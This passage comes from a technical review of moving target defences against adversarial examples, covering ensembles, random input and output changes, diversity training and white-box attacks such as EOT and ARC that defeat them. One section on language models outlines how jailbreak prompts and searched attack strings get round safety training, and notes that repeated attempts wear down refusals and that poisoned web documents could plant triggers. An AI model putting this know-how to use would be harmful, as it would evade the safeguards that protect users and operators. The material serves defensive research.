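where λ sets how much weight the similarity gets. Most attacks follow the gradient, so if two students' gradients point in different directions, a perturbation computed on one should work less well on the other.

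Each device receives one student model. When an input arrives, a scheduler picks which device's student answers it, with probabilities that come from a game between defender and attacker. The students stay the same, so the defence hides only the scheduler's choice.

The attacker in this design has several surrogate models. For each image, the attacker prepares one adversarial example on every surrogate, submits them all and counts how often each surrogate's examples succeed. Against a fixed model, the attacker gradually finds the surrogate that resembles it most. When the defence rotates between students, the counts combine results from different models, so the surrogate with the highest count may be a poor match for the student that handles the next query.

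In 2020 Qian and colleagues claimed an accuracy gain of about 43% against a strong black-box attack on a large collection of photographs. They designed the defence only for black-box attackers, and it needs a working link between the devices. A drone that is jammed or keeping radio silence would have to rely on its own student model, making it a fixed target unless it could carry the whole set of models.

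### Random changes to inputs and outputs

A defender can also keep the model fixed and change its inputs. Before classifying each image, the system might shift it, resize it or add noise, choosing at random each time. This takes few extra resources because it needs no new models. The attacker doesn't know which transformation the next input will undergo, and a perturbation tuned to exact pixel positions may no longer line up. Radio receivers get some of this protection without deliberate changes, since simulations by Flowers and colleagues showed that a small unplanned shift in timing weakens an attack.

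An attacker who knows the range of transformations can prepare for all of them by computing the gradient for many randomly transformed versions of the input and following the average. The random differences largely cancel out, leaving a perturbation that works on most versions. Averaging 100 versions reduces the random part of the gradient to about a tenth but takes 100 times as much computation, which is usually practical for an attacker working on a private copy of the model.

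Randomising the output protects against a different attacker. The system might add a little noise to its confidence scor occasionally return a label other than the most likely one. *Toward Effective Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial AI* (Martin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), presented at a military communications conference, describes a defence that includes random output decisions.

The noise mainly disrupts query attacks that estimate the gradient from scores. Suppose a small change to one feature raises the score by 0.001, and the defender adds noise with a typical size of 0.01. The attacker has to compare two noisy scores, and must average about 200 such comparisons to reduce the noise to the size of the effect. An attack that needed 1,000 queries might then need 200,000 or more. Noise of this size would rarely change the label, so legitimate users would hardly notice it.

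Adding noise to a model's outputs does not protect it against an attacker who has its parameters, because the attacker computes gradients from the scores before the noise is added. Adversarial examples prepared on a surrogate model also still work, because the underlying model misclassifies them with or without the noise.

Random defences have generally provided less protection in adaptive tests than in their original evaluations. Several of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke used random changes or combined several models. The attacks averaged over the randomness or targeted all the models together, so they did not need to predict the next random draw.

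### Choosing a defence for each input

All the designs so far rely on hiding something from the attacker. *SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025), an intrusion detection system, changes its defence from one input to the next but is not designed to be unpredictable. It is based on the observation that no single defence works best against every attack.

Researchers trained ten defences, including four kinds of adversarial training, and tested them against nine attacks. For each attacked sample of network traffic, they recorded which defence did best. They then trained a separate model to predict the best defence from the sample. To save computing time, they trained it only on the samples about which an early version of the model was most uncertain. On one dataset, 1% of the samples was enough.

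Chen and colleagues tested SAGE on four public datasets of network traffic and measured its macro F1 score. The F1 score of a class is high only if the detector finds most cases of that class and raises few false alarms, and the macro score is the average over all classes. The table shows mean scores over the nine attacks, at perturbation strengths absent from SAGE's training. The last column gives the score of an ideal selector that always picks the best defence.

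| Dataset | No defence | Random choice | Best single defence | SAGE | Ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 35.8 | 64.2 | 76.2 | 85.0 | 93.4 |
| WUSTL-IIoT | 30.2 | 43.3 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 83.3 |
| X-IIoTID | 18.0 | 59.8 | 80.3 | 84.9 | 95.9 |
| Edge-IIoTset | 70.6 | 69.2 | 79.7 | 82.6 | 86.5 |

SAGE beat the best single defence by 2 to 9 points. The paper's abstract instead gives an average improvement of 201%, which comes from the WUSTL-IIoT dataset alone. Chen and colleagues averaged the percentage improvements across the nine attacks on that dataset. Nearly all of the 201% comes from one attack, DeepFool, under which the score rose from 2.1 to 40.5, an improvement of 1,800%. SAGE did worse than the best single defence under five of the nine attacks.

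The selector also depends on having been trained on similar attacks. When Chen and colleagues left DeepFool and two other attacks out of training, the score under DeepFool on WUSTL-IIoT fell to 1.0, but the averages over all nine attacks fell by only 1 to 6 points.

SAGE is fast enough for many networks. It took 0.85 to 1.01 milliseconds per sample on a server with a powerful graphics processor, while trying every defence took 23 to 27 milliseconds.

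The random-choice column matters more for moving target defence. A system that picked one of the ten defences at random scored 10 to 20 points below the best single defence on every dataset, because the defences varied widely in quality and it often picked a weak one. On Edge-IIoTset it did slightly worse than no defence.

These attackers did not adapt, however, so the test shows the drawback of randomness but not its possible benefit. An attacker who knew the defender always used the same defence could design an attack against it, and that defence's lead over random choice might then shrink. An attacker could also try to mislead SAGE's selector into choosing a weak defence, which the evaluation did not cover either.

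### Moving target defence for language models

Attackers can make a language model ignore its safety training by adding text to a forbidden request. Some write persuasive stories or instructions, while others run a computer search for a string of apparently meaningless characters that works on a particular model. A defender can vary the prompt, the decoding or the model to try to make these prepared attacks outdated.

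The operator could vary the prompt by rotating the hidden instructions placed before each conversation. The system could also make several copies of the user's request, change some characters at random in each, and follow the majority of the model's responses. Attack strings found by computer search often stop working if a few characters change. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a string of 100 characters stays intact about once in 38,000 attempts. A persuasive story survives a few typing errors much better because its meaning remains clear. The random changes can also damage ordinary requests, especially those that contain code, coordinates or unfamiliar names.

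Decoding turns the model's probabilities into text by choosing one word or part of a word at a time. Most commercial services already make this choice partly at random, and a defender could vary how random it is. This changes which of the likely answers appears without changing what the model has learned. As with any fresh random draw, an attacker can repeat a request until it succeeds. A system that refuses a harmful request 95% of the time would refuse all of 50 independent attempts only about 8% of the time.

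Models from different developers differ more than noisy copies of a single base model, so switching between them probably gives the most variety. It is also the most expensive option, because the operator has to test and secure every model. Staff may also get different answers to the same question. The models are not fully independent either, because developers collect much of their training text from the same public web, so a few hundred poisoned documents could plant the same trigger in more than one of them.

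## Which model should answer, and how different must the models be?

A defender who switches between models must decide how often each one answers. Equal odds are the simplest choice, but the weakest model then answers as often as the strongest. MTDeep and StratDef both calculate better odds, which helps somewhat. How much the models differ in their mistakes matters more, because no choice of odds protects against an input that fools all of them.

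### A game against an attacker who knows the odds

In MTDeep, Sengupta and colleagues treat the choice of odds as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The defender sets the probability that each network will answer an input. An attacker can estimate these probabilities by watching the system for long enough, so the game assumes that the attacker knows them. The attacker still doesn't know which network will answer the next input, and therefore picks the attack most likely to succeed given these probabilities.

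Most users are not attackers, so the defender also has to protect ordinary accuracy. The best probabilities are those that maximise

α × (accuracy under the attacker's best attack) + (1 − α) × (accuracy on ordinary inputs)

where α is the chance that an input comes from an attacker.

Sengupta and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with three kinds of network: a convolutional network (CNN), which detects small local patterns; a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which connects every unit to every unit in the next layer; and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN), which processes the image as a sequence. Each classified at least 98.3% of clean digits correctly. The attacker could choose among three sets of FGSM examples, one made for each network. The table shows the resulting accuracy when α is 1. The bottom two rows are weighted averages of the three above.

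| Who answers | Attack made for the CNN | Attack made for the MLP | Attack made for the HRNN | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 11.6% | 47.5% | 74.7% | 11.6% |
| MLP | 36.4% | 2.0% | 38.1% | 2.0% |
| HRNN | 35.7% | 24.1% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Even mix | 27.9% | 24.5% | 40.8% | 24.5% |
| MTDeep's mix | 29.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% |

MTDeep's mix uses the CNN for 27.4% of inputs, the MLP for 6.1% and the HRNN for 66.5%. Against the attack made for the MLP, for example, its accuracy is

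0.274 × 47.5 + 0.061 × 2.0 + 0.665 × 24.1 ≈ 29.2%

All three attacks now do equally well, so knowing the odds no longer helps the attacker choose between them. If the defender used the CNN more often, the attack made for the CNN would do more damage, and the attacker would switch to it.

The mix raises worst-case accuracy by about 17.5 percentage points over the best single network. Nearly 13 of those points come from switching between networks, and fewer than 5 from calculating the odds of choosing each one. The system still misreads more than two thirds of attacked digits. Sengupta and colleagues offer MTDeep as an addition to other defences.

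They also tested six well-known networks against universal perturbations on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The best mix classified 42% of attacked photographs correctly. Four of the six networks scored between 16% and 22% against the perturbation made for them, and the other two scored below 7%. Two of the networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, have very similar designs, and a perturbation made for either one cut the other's accuracy to about 27%. The best mix leaves out VGG-16. The benefit of adding networks levelled off as the set grew.

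Switching lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the most accurate network no longer answers all of them. On digits, MTDeep's mix loses only 0.3 points of clean accuracy, and its benefit under attack outweighs that loss once about 2% of inputs are attacks. On ImageNet, it would classify 91.7% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 95.5% for ResNet-152, the best network. By the game's measure, this mix beats ResNet-152 alone only if at least 13% of inputs are attacks, although a lighter mix would do so from about 5%. Few military sensors are likely to face attacks that often. However, a commander may care far more about attacked inputs than others, and could set α higher to reflect that.

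### Measuring how differently the models fail

Sengupta and colleagues introduced a measure called differential immunity to show whether a set of models is worth switching between. For each attack, it compares the fooling rate (the percentage of inputs misclassified) on the most vulnerable model with the rate on the least vulnerable:

δ = min over attacks of (max fooling rate − min fooling rate + 1) / (max fooling rate + 1)

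The value is near 1 when every attack on the list works well on one model and badly on at least one other, and near 0 when at least one attack works about equally well on all of them.

In the digit experiment, the attack made for the CNN fooled the CNN 88.4% of the time and the MLP, the network it affected least, 63.6% of the time. That gives (88.4 − 63.6 + 1) / (88.4 + 1), or 0.29. The attack made for the MLP gives 0.47 and the one made for the HRNN gives 0.72, so δ is 0.29, the lowest of the three. The networks shared many weaknesses despite their quite different architectures. For the ImageNet networks, Sengupta and colleagues report a δ of 0.34, but their published fooling rates give 0.40 under the formula.

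The measure is limited because it depends only on the most and least vulnerable models. A defender could add ten exact copies of the CNN to the digit system without changing δ, but the copies would add no protection.

A more serious problem is that δ, like the game itself, covers only the attacks on the list, and Sengupta and colleagues made each of those attacks for a single network. The list therefore leaves out the joint attack that Song and colleagues warned of, in which one perturbation fools every network. Including it would add a column to the table. If every network scored 10% in that column, every mix would also score 10%, and δ would drop to about 0.01.

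### The same game with hardened networks

MTDeep repeats the digit experiment with adversarially trained networks and gives the attacker a Carlini–Wagner attack as a fourth option. This table shows the share of attacked digits that the system gets wrong. The figures for the two mixes are again weighted averages.

| Who answers | FGSM for the CNN | FGSM for the MLP | FGSM for the HRNN | Carlini–Wagner | Worst case |
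|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 5.8% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 20% | 20% |
| MLP | 4.0% | 13.0% | 36.8% | 10% | 36.8% |
| HRNN | 4.1% | 12.1% | 6.8% | 40% | 40% |
| Even mix | 4.6% | 9.1% | 15.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| 60% CNN, 40% MLP | 5.1% | 6.5% | 16.2% | 16% | 16.2% |

The even mix does worse than the CNN alone because it sends a third of the inputs to an HRNN that the Carlini–Wagner attack fools 40% of the time. Random switching can therefore weaken a system that already has one good model.

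The paper gives MTDeep an error of about 24% in this test. That can't be the solution of the game, since the defender can get an error of 20% by using the CNN every time. The figure is close to the even mix's 23.3%. The real solution is near the 60/40 split in the last row, with an error of about 16%.

Even that improvement is uncertain, because the Carlini–Wagner figures come from only 20 images. The CNN misread four of them and the MLP two. Four errors in 20 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%, and the four-percentage-point gain over the CNN amounts to less than one image.

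### How StratDef selects its models

MTDeep takes its set of networks as given, whereas StratDef, which Rashid and Such designed for malware detection, first selects its models from a pool of candidates. The candidates come from four families: decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible gap. Each family includes ordinary models and versions with a defence, such as adversarial training.

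The defender generates adversarial malware and tests every candidate against mixtures in which 0% to 100% of the samples are adversarial. At each level, a candidate receives the score

accuracy + F1 + AUC − false positive rate − false negative rate

where AUC measures how reliably the model rates malware as more suspicious than harmless software. A defender who worries most about false alarms could give that term more weight.

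Rashid and Such compared two ways of using the scores. "Best" takes the five highest-scoring models at each level, even if they all belong to one family. "Variety" takes the top model from each family, on the theory that an adversarial example is less likely to transfer between families. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual features, while a neural network combines many features at once, so a change that fools one may not fool the other. "Variety" limited transfer only slightly better than "Best".

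StratDef can then set the odds of each model answering in three ways. The first is a game like MTDeep's, except that an attack counts for less if it seldom produces a usable example. This matters with malware because many of an attack's changes would stop the program from working. The second is to rank the models by score and make each one's probability proportional to its rank, so four models would answer 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The third is to use equal odds. The game did slightly better than the ranking, and equal odds did worst.

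Against the strongest attacker, however, the game used no more than 30% of the selected models. Rashid and Such point out that an attacker can learn the behaviour of a small set more easily, but a large set is more likely to contain a weak model that happens to answer an adversarial input. On Android malware, the best version of StratDef reached 52.6% accuracy at the highest threat level, where single models with heavy adversarial training also passed 50%.

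The attackers in this test trained one surrogate from each family but prepared each example on only one surrogate. The results, like MTDeep's, therefore don't cover examples designed to fool several families at once.

### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

Models often share weaknesses even when their starting values, designs or training data differ. Sengupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on separate portions of the data. Martin and colleagues found that their ensemble lacked diversity too.

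Models that perform the same task well can differ only so much, because they all have to respond to the features that distinguish the classes. Two accurate truck detectors can respond differently to irrelevant details, but both have to respond to wheels. An attacker who disturbs the features that both models need has a good chance of fooling both.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, measured this effect on ImageNet. They started with ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 36 network designs. For the transfer test, they used small versions of four designs as surrogates and eight larger designs as targets. The attack was a variant of PGD that transfers well between designs, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked photographs, so a low figure means the attack transferred well.

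| Attacker's surrogate | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarial training protected the targets quite well from examples made on ordinary surrogates, but adversarially trained targets did worse than ordinary ones when the surrogate had also been adversarially trained. Examples transferred even more strongly between adversarially trained networks of related designs. Those transferred from one convolutional network to another reduced the target's accuracy to 9.0% on average.

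To find out why, Awad and colleagues looked at which parts of a photograph influenced the networks' answers. For a picture of an ostrich, an ordinary network relied heavily on feather texture and patches of background, while the adversarially trained version of the same network relied on the head, body and legs. If adversarial training generally makes networks rely on features like these, it also makes them more alike. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a few examples.

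The transfer test also allowed perturbations up to eight times the 2/255 limit used in training. Most of the adversarially trained networks classified only 57% to 69% of clean photographs correctly. Networks trained against stronger attacks might hold up better. Even so, the result suggests a problem for moving target defence, because adversarial training is the best way to harden each model but may also make the models more alike. Attackers could exploit that similarity without inside knowledge by using freely available adversarially trained networks as surrogates.

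Two more recent measurements gave opposite results. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) tested transfer between radio classifiers that were all transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The surrogates differed from the target in the number of layers, the size of the internal representations and how they divided the signal into patches. The adversarial examples still transferred well, so changing the dimensions of one design is probably not enough to prevent transfer.

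Transfer was much weaker in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026), which attacked models that predict conditions inside a nuclear plant. Each attack changed a single input value. Attacks that succeeded on one design worked on the others 2% to 36% of the time. The most specialised attacks exploited a recurrent component that the other designs lacked, and only 2% to 6% of them transferred. The paper recommends combining different designs, arguing that an input optimised for one is unlikely to fool the rest. That reasoning does not cover an input optimised against all of them. Changing one value also gives an attacker far fewer options than changing a whole image or radio signal.

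### Training models to disagree

If models don't become different on their own, a defender can train them to differ. One early method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), lets the models share the same correct label but trains them to differ on the wrong ones (*Beware the Black-Box*, 2020). For an image of a truck, one model's second-ranked label might be "bus" and another's "ship". A perturbation that pushes the first model towards "bus" should then have less effect on the second. Later attacks that simply ran for more steps showed that ADP was less robust than it had seemed.

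*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) works on the gradients instead. The training minimises

average loss of the models + λ × log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b))

where gₐ and g_b are the gradients of two models and the sum runs over all pairs. The cosine is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A larger λ makes the models differ more but lowers their accuracy on clean inputs. EI-MTD, the design that spreads small models over a network, uses the same general approach.

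A third method, *DVERGE* (2020), is designed to give each model different weaknesses. *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021) describes it as training each model on adversarial samples generated from the others, so that each model learns to resist samples that fool the others. Training takes slightly less time than ordinary adversarial training, and the transfer of adversarial samples between the models falls early in the process. In the same experiments, ADP added little robustness.

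Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, tested how well such differences protect a system that draws one model at random. Each of their three CIFAR-10 networks, trained with DVERGE, misclassified almost all PGD examples made for itself but correctly classified about 87% of those made for the other two. This is an excellent set by the standards of MTDeep, as its δ would be about 0.87, three times that of the digit networks. If an attacker had to target one network, the system's accuracy would be about (0 + 87 + 87) / 3 = 58%.

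Dbouk and Shanbhag then attacked all three networks together, and accuracy fell to 14.9% with the usual limit of 8/255. A single adversarially trained network of the same design scored 45.7% under PGD. If the transfer tests used a similar limit, even a very high differential immunity is a poor predictor of accuracy when the attacker targets the whole set.

The toy model with 1,000 weights of +1 or −1 helps explain this. Suppose a second model also has 1,000 such weights, unrelated to the first model's, and both models give an input a score of +4. An attack on the first model that shifts each feature by 0.01 lowers its score by 10 but typically changes the second model's score by only about 0.3, so the attack doesn't transfer. But the two models' weights agree on about 500 features. If the attacker changes only those, both scores fall by about 5, to about −1, and the same input fools both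 models.

Adding models would make it harder to fool them all, but only slowly. With 20 unrelated models, the attacker could shift each feature in the direction that lowers most of the models' scores. Each score would fall by about 1.8, so the attacker would need shifts of about 0.023 to fool all 20. The required shift grows roughly with the square root of the number of models. Real networks are more complicated, but they also have many more features than the toy example, which gives an attacker more directions to combine.

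A poorly designed joint attack makes diversity look better than it is. The standard attack follows the average gradient of all the models. If two models' gradients are equal and opposite at some input, the average is zero, so the attack leaves the input unchanged and the measured accuracy is 100%. An attacker who ignored one model and attacked the other would succeed half the time. Training that drives gradients apart creates this situation, so it can raise measured robustness without raising real robustness.

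Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, avoids the problem by working through the models one at a time. For each model, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and adjusts the perturbation to cross it. It keeps the adjustment only if the system's overall accuracy does not rise. On the three DVERGE networks, accuracy was 43.4% under the average-gradient attack, almost three times the accuracy under ARC.

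Dbouk and Shanbhag also describe a newer method, TRS, based on a proof that low transfer requires models to be smooth as well as to have different gradients. A model is smooth if its gradient changes slowly as the input changes. Without smoothness, the gradients of two models may differ at the original input but line up a short distance away, where the attack ends.

### Two views of one radio signal

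Radio models can also differ in their input, because a receiver can describe the same signal in two ways. The I and Q values show how the signal changes over time. A Fourier transform converts them into the signal's strength and phase at each frequency. Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021), in *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, trained the same four network designs on each description and tested whether attacks transferred from one to the other.

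The table gives their results on four modulations from RML2018.01A at a signal-to-noise ratio of 18 dB. The perturbation had about 16% of the signal's power. BIM is an iterative form of FGSM.

| Network design | FGSM on time-domain model | Same examples, frequency-domain model | BIM on frequency-domain model | Same examples, time-domain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 51.7% | 70.7% | 43.0% | 63.6% |
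| Convolutional | 43.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 74.2% |
| Recurrent | 54.2% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 74.7% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 25.9% | 40.4% | 15.4% | 63.4% |

The model in the other domain always did better than the one under attack, by anywhere from 7 to 48 points. The convolutional network recovered most of its accuracy when the attack came from the time domain, but much less when it came from the frequency domain. A defender would have to measure each pair of models before relying on it.

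Sahay and colleagues then built a receiver that uses convolutional and mixed networks in both domains and averages all their outputs instead of drawing one network at random. They attacked it with BIM examples prepared on a separate surrogate, a widely used radio classifier, with a perturbation at a tenth of the signal's power. On RML2016.10a, the receiver classified 90.5% of the signals correctly, compared with 22.2% without a defence. An ordinary ensemble, whose members all had the same design and input, reached 25.9%, only 3.7 percentage points better than no defence.

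Part of the improvement came from Sahay and colleagues also training their networks on many noisy copies of each signal, which by itself raised a single network's accuracy to 47.9%. The advantage over other defences was smaller on the second dataset, where a defence that compresses each signal before classifying it did about as well.

The surrogate attacker in this test did not know the models' designs or domains. An attacker who knew both would have a much easier task. The Fourier transform is a fixed operation, so the attacker can compute gradients through it as easily as through any other layer of a network. A model that works on frequencies still depends only on the same 256 I and Q values, so the attacker can search for one perturbation of those values that fools both models, as Dbouk and Shanbhag did with images. The evaluation did not include this attack.

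### Different sensors

Separate sensors can differ more fundamentally than two descriptions of one signal because they can measure different physical properties. A pattern painted on a vehicle changes the camera image but may barely affect the vehicle's heat or radar reflection. To fool all three sensors, an opponent has to alter three physical properties at once, and no calculation can combine those changes into one perturbation if paint doesn't affect heat. This supports Zhang and colleagues' advice to combine several kinds of sensor.

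When sensors fail independently, that is a stronger reason to combine their models than to switch between them. If an attack fools a camera's model 90% of the time and an infrared model 10% of the time, a system that picks one of the two at random is wrong 50% of the time. If the errors are independent, a system that acts only when both models agree accepts a wrong label at most 9% of the time.

The second system, however, leaves many inputs undecided. In the same example, the two models disagree on 82% of attacked inputs, and a third sensor or a person must settle each one. This would frustrate an opponent who wants a target misidentified, but it might be enough for one who only needs to slow the system down.

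## Does movement stop an attacker who knows the whole defence?

Movement mostly doesn't stop an attacker who knows the whole defence. An attacker who has all the defender's models, and knows how the defender chooses between them, can search for one perturbation that fools most of them. This attacker lacks only the outcome of the next random draw. Researchers have argued since 2020 about how much that secret protects the defender. Much depends on how often a single perturbation can fool several models.

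### A test with three layers of randomness

Martin and colleagues tested moving target defence in 2021 with forward-deployed systems in mind, such as face recognition and object detection. Their defence had three layers. The first was an ensemble of deep networks, trained to be diverse. The second applied a random affine transformation to each input, which can rotate, shift, stretch and skew an image. The third made the output decision partly random. The attacks were iterative and gradient-based, like PGD.

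Martin and colleagues report that the strategy was ineffective against a white-box attacker, who could completely circumvent the random outputs with a deterministic surrogate. This is a stand-in for the system that always gives the same answer to the same input, and someone who has the models can make one by leaving out the random step.

Suppose a system returns its most likely label 90% of the time and its second most likely label otherwise. The attacker removes that random step and uses the gradient of the remaining model to perturb a picture of a truck until "bus" becomes the most likely label. The complete system then returns "bus" 90% of the time. The random step still occasionally produces the right label under attack, but on clean images it makes a tenth of the otherwise correct labels wrong.

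The ensemble had a different weakness in that its networks lacked the diversity the defence needed. Martin and colleagues also tested a black-box attacker who used an ensemble of models as the surrogate. They concluded that moving target defence against black-box attacks depends crucially on adversarial examples not transferring between models. So even against black-box attackers, the defence relies on a property that designers have found hard to create, as the tests of diversity training showed.

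### Averaging over the defender's choices

The mathematics of the white-box attack is a small change to the attacker's problem that Mądry and colleagues wrote down for a fixed model. The attacker now looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise the average of L(θᵢ, t(x + δ), y) over all δ in S

where the average runs over the models i, weighted by their odds of answering, and over the random transformations t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. At each step of PGD, the attacker therefore draws a number of transformations, computes the gradient for each one on every model, and moves the input along the weighted mean. With a handful of models the attacker can work out that part of the average exactly and needs to sample only the transformations.

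Athalye and colleagues named this method expectation over transformation (EOT) in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). They weren't trying to beat random defences. Adversarial images tended to stop working when a camera saw them from a new angle, and averaging over many possible views produced perturbations that survived the change. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the method worked for transformations of the form

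t(x) = Ax + b

such as rotation, rescaling and added noise. These are affine transformations, the same kind that Martin and colleagues used as their second layer. An attacker who wants a painted pattern to fool a passing drone has to allow for changes of angle and distance anyway, so a defender who adds a few more at random may not make the task much harder.

The attack takes little expertise. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a ready-made function that averages a model's predictions and gradients over as many random transformations as the user chooses. With three models, 30 transformations and 40 steps, the attacker computes 3,600 gradients instead of 40, which takes 18 seconds per image at five milliseconds per gradient.

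*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (June 2026) presents SAFER, which combines a model's answers to several randomly altered versions of each input. When the attacker averaged the gradient over eight such versions per step, SAFER had only a small advantage over the same model without it. Its advantage was much larger against transferred adversarial examples, so the paper claims robustness only to black-box transfer attacks.

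Averaging removes only random distortion, so a defence that always distorts a model's scores in the same misleading direction survives it. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) makes this argument for attackers who can only submit queries. A white-box attacker can remove fixed or random distortion by computing the gradient without it.

### Two pairs of linear classifiers

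A small example shows when switching helps, and also when averaging gives the wrong answer. Three linear models look at the same input, which has two features. The attacker may change the features by d₁ and d₂, as long as d₁² + d₂² is no more than 1. Each model labels the input correctly while its score is above zero:

A: 0.8 − d₁

B: 0.8 − 0.6d₁ − 0.8d₂

C: 0.8 − d₂

An attacker can fool any one of the three models, because a change of size 1 in that model's most sensitive direction lowers its score to −0.2. The table shows how different changes affect all three scores.

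| Change (d₁, d₂) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (1, 0) | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| (0.89, 0.45) | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.35 |
| (0.70, 0.70) | 0.10 | −0.18 | 0.10 |

Switching between models A and B doesn't help the defender, because the change in the third row makes both models give the wrong answer. That change lies about halfway between the two models' sensitive directions, which are 53 degrees apart.

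Switching between A and C does help. Their directions are at right angles, so fooling both would require d₁ and d₂ to each exceed 0.8, a total change of at least 1.13. This is over the attacker's limit, so the attacker can fool only one model. If the system picks either model with equal probability, it is right half the time, whereas either model alone would always be wrong. A limit of 1.2 would remove this benefit, because one perturbation could then fool both models.

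The last row shows a case where averaging fails. Against A and C at equal odds, the average gradient points along the diagonal, and the attack ends near (0.70, 0.70), where both models are still right. A tester who used only this attack would report 100% accuracy for a system whose true accuracy is 50%. Running the attack for longer would not help, because the diagonal gives the highest average loss. Loss is only a smooth substitute for the errors the attacker wants, and with the usual loss function the average is higher here when both models are close to an error than when one of them makes an error.

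Dbouk and Shanbhag proved in 2022 that this problem applies to linear models in general. At each step, the averaged attack takes the same step PGD would take against a single auxiliary classifier whose weights blend those of the real models. That classifier may not resemble any model the defender is using.

### Can a random choice beat every fixed model?

The case for randomness comes from game theory. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treated defence as a game in which a defender picks a two-class classifier and an attacker picks an attack. They assumed that the attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each input changed or for the distance moved, since a real attacker has limited computing power and wants to avoid detection. Under this assumption, no fixed classifier and fixed attack can be in equilibrium. Once the attacker has found the best attack on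 one classifier, the defender does better by switching to another, which has a different best attack.

Their proof that randomness helps starts from any fixed classifier and mixes it with the best reply to the attack on it. In one illustration, eight inputs lie close enough to the boundary for an attack to succeed. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which stops five of these attacks but makes four new ones possible, for a total of seven. If the defender instead chooses between the original classifier and a second one with equal odds, two of the original attacks always work, the other six work half the time, and three new ones also work half the time. The average number of successful attacks is then 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

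Pinot and colleagues then built such a mixture for CIFAR-10. They trained one network adversarially and a second on adversarial examples made for the first, and used the second for 20% of the inputs. Under PGD with averaged gradients, the mixture classified 55% of the images correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. It lost three percentage points of accuracy on clean images.

That advantage didn't hold when Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the mixture with several network designs and attacked it with ARC, their method of working through the models one at a time. The table gives robust accuracy with the limit at 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

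| Dataset | One adversarially trained network | Random pair, averaged PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The pair looked better than the single network on every dataset under the original attack, but worse on all of them under the improved one. Ten random restarts had not exposed the problem on CIFAR-10, where measured accuracy was 63.0%, slightly higher than under the plain averaged attack. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the odds of using each network under ARC, the best policy was to use the adversarially trained network every time.

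This result refutes the measured benefit of one mixture, but not the theorem, because the theorem concerns ideal classifiers and an attacker subject to a penalty. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier et al., 2021) strengthened the theory by showing that the game has an equilibrium if both sides may choose at random. However, there was still no way to tell whether a particular set of trained models would benefit from being mixed.

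### When two models are better than one

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, supplied an exact test for two models. Let η₁ and η₂ be the models' error rates under attack. Let q be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either model but has no single perturbation that fools both, like the input in the example with A and C. Random choice beats the better model if and only if

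q > |η₁ − η₂|

and the best odds are then exactly equal, with an error rate of

(η₁ + η₂ − q) / 2

Let q be the share of inputs on which each of two models can be fooled, but no single perturbation fools both. If the models' error rates are 50% and 54% and q is 10%, choosing between them at random gives an error rate of 47%, three points lower than the better model's. If q is only 3%, the random choice gives 50.5%, so the defender should drop the weaker model. When two models have equal error rates, choosing at random can at best halve the error, and only if no perturbation fools both.

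The condition explains why Pinot and colleagues' mixture failed. An attacker could fool its second network on practically every input, so η₂ was 100%, while η₁ was about 54% for the CIFAR-10 network in the table. For the pair to help, q would have had to exceed 46% of all inputs. This means that about 84% of the inputs where the first network was vulnerable would have needed to have no perturbation that fooled both networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag consider a large q very hard to achieve in practice because adversarial examples transfer between networks.

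The theorem also conflicts with the precise odds calculated in MTDeep, where a 60/40 split between two networks was best in one of the games. MTDeep's attacker has to choose one prepared attack for all inputs, whereas Dbouk and Shanbhag's attacker picks the most damaging perturbation for each input, as a real white-box attacker would. Against their attacker, another choice always does at least as well as a 60/40 split of two models.

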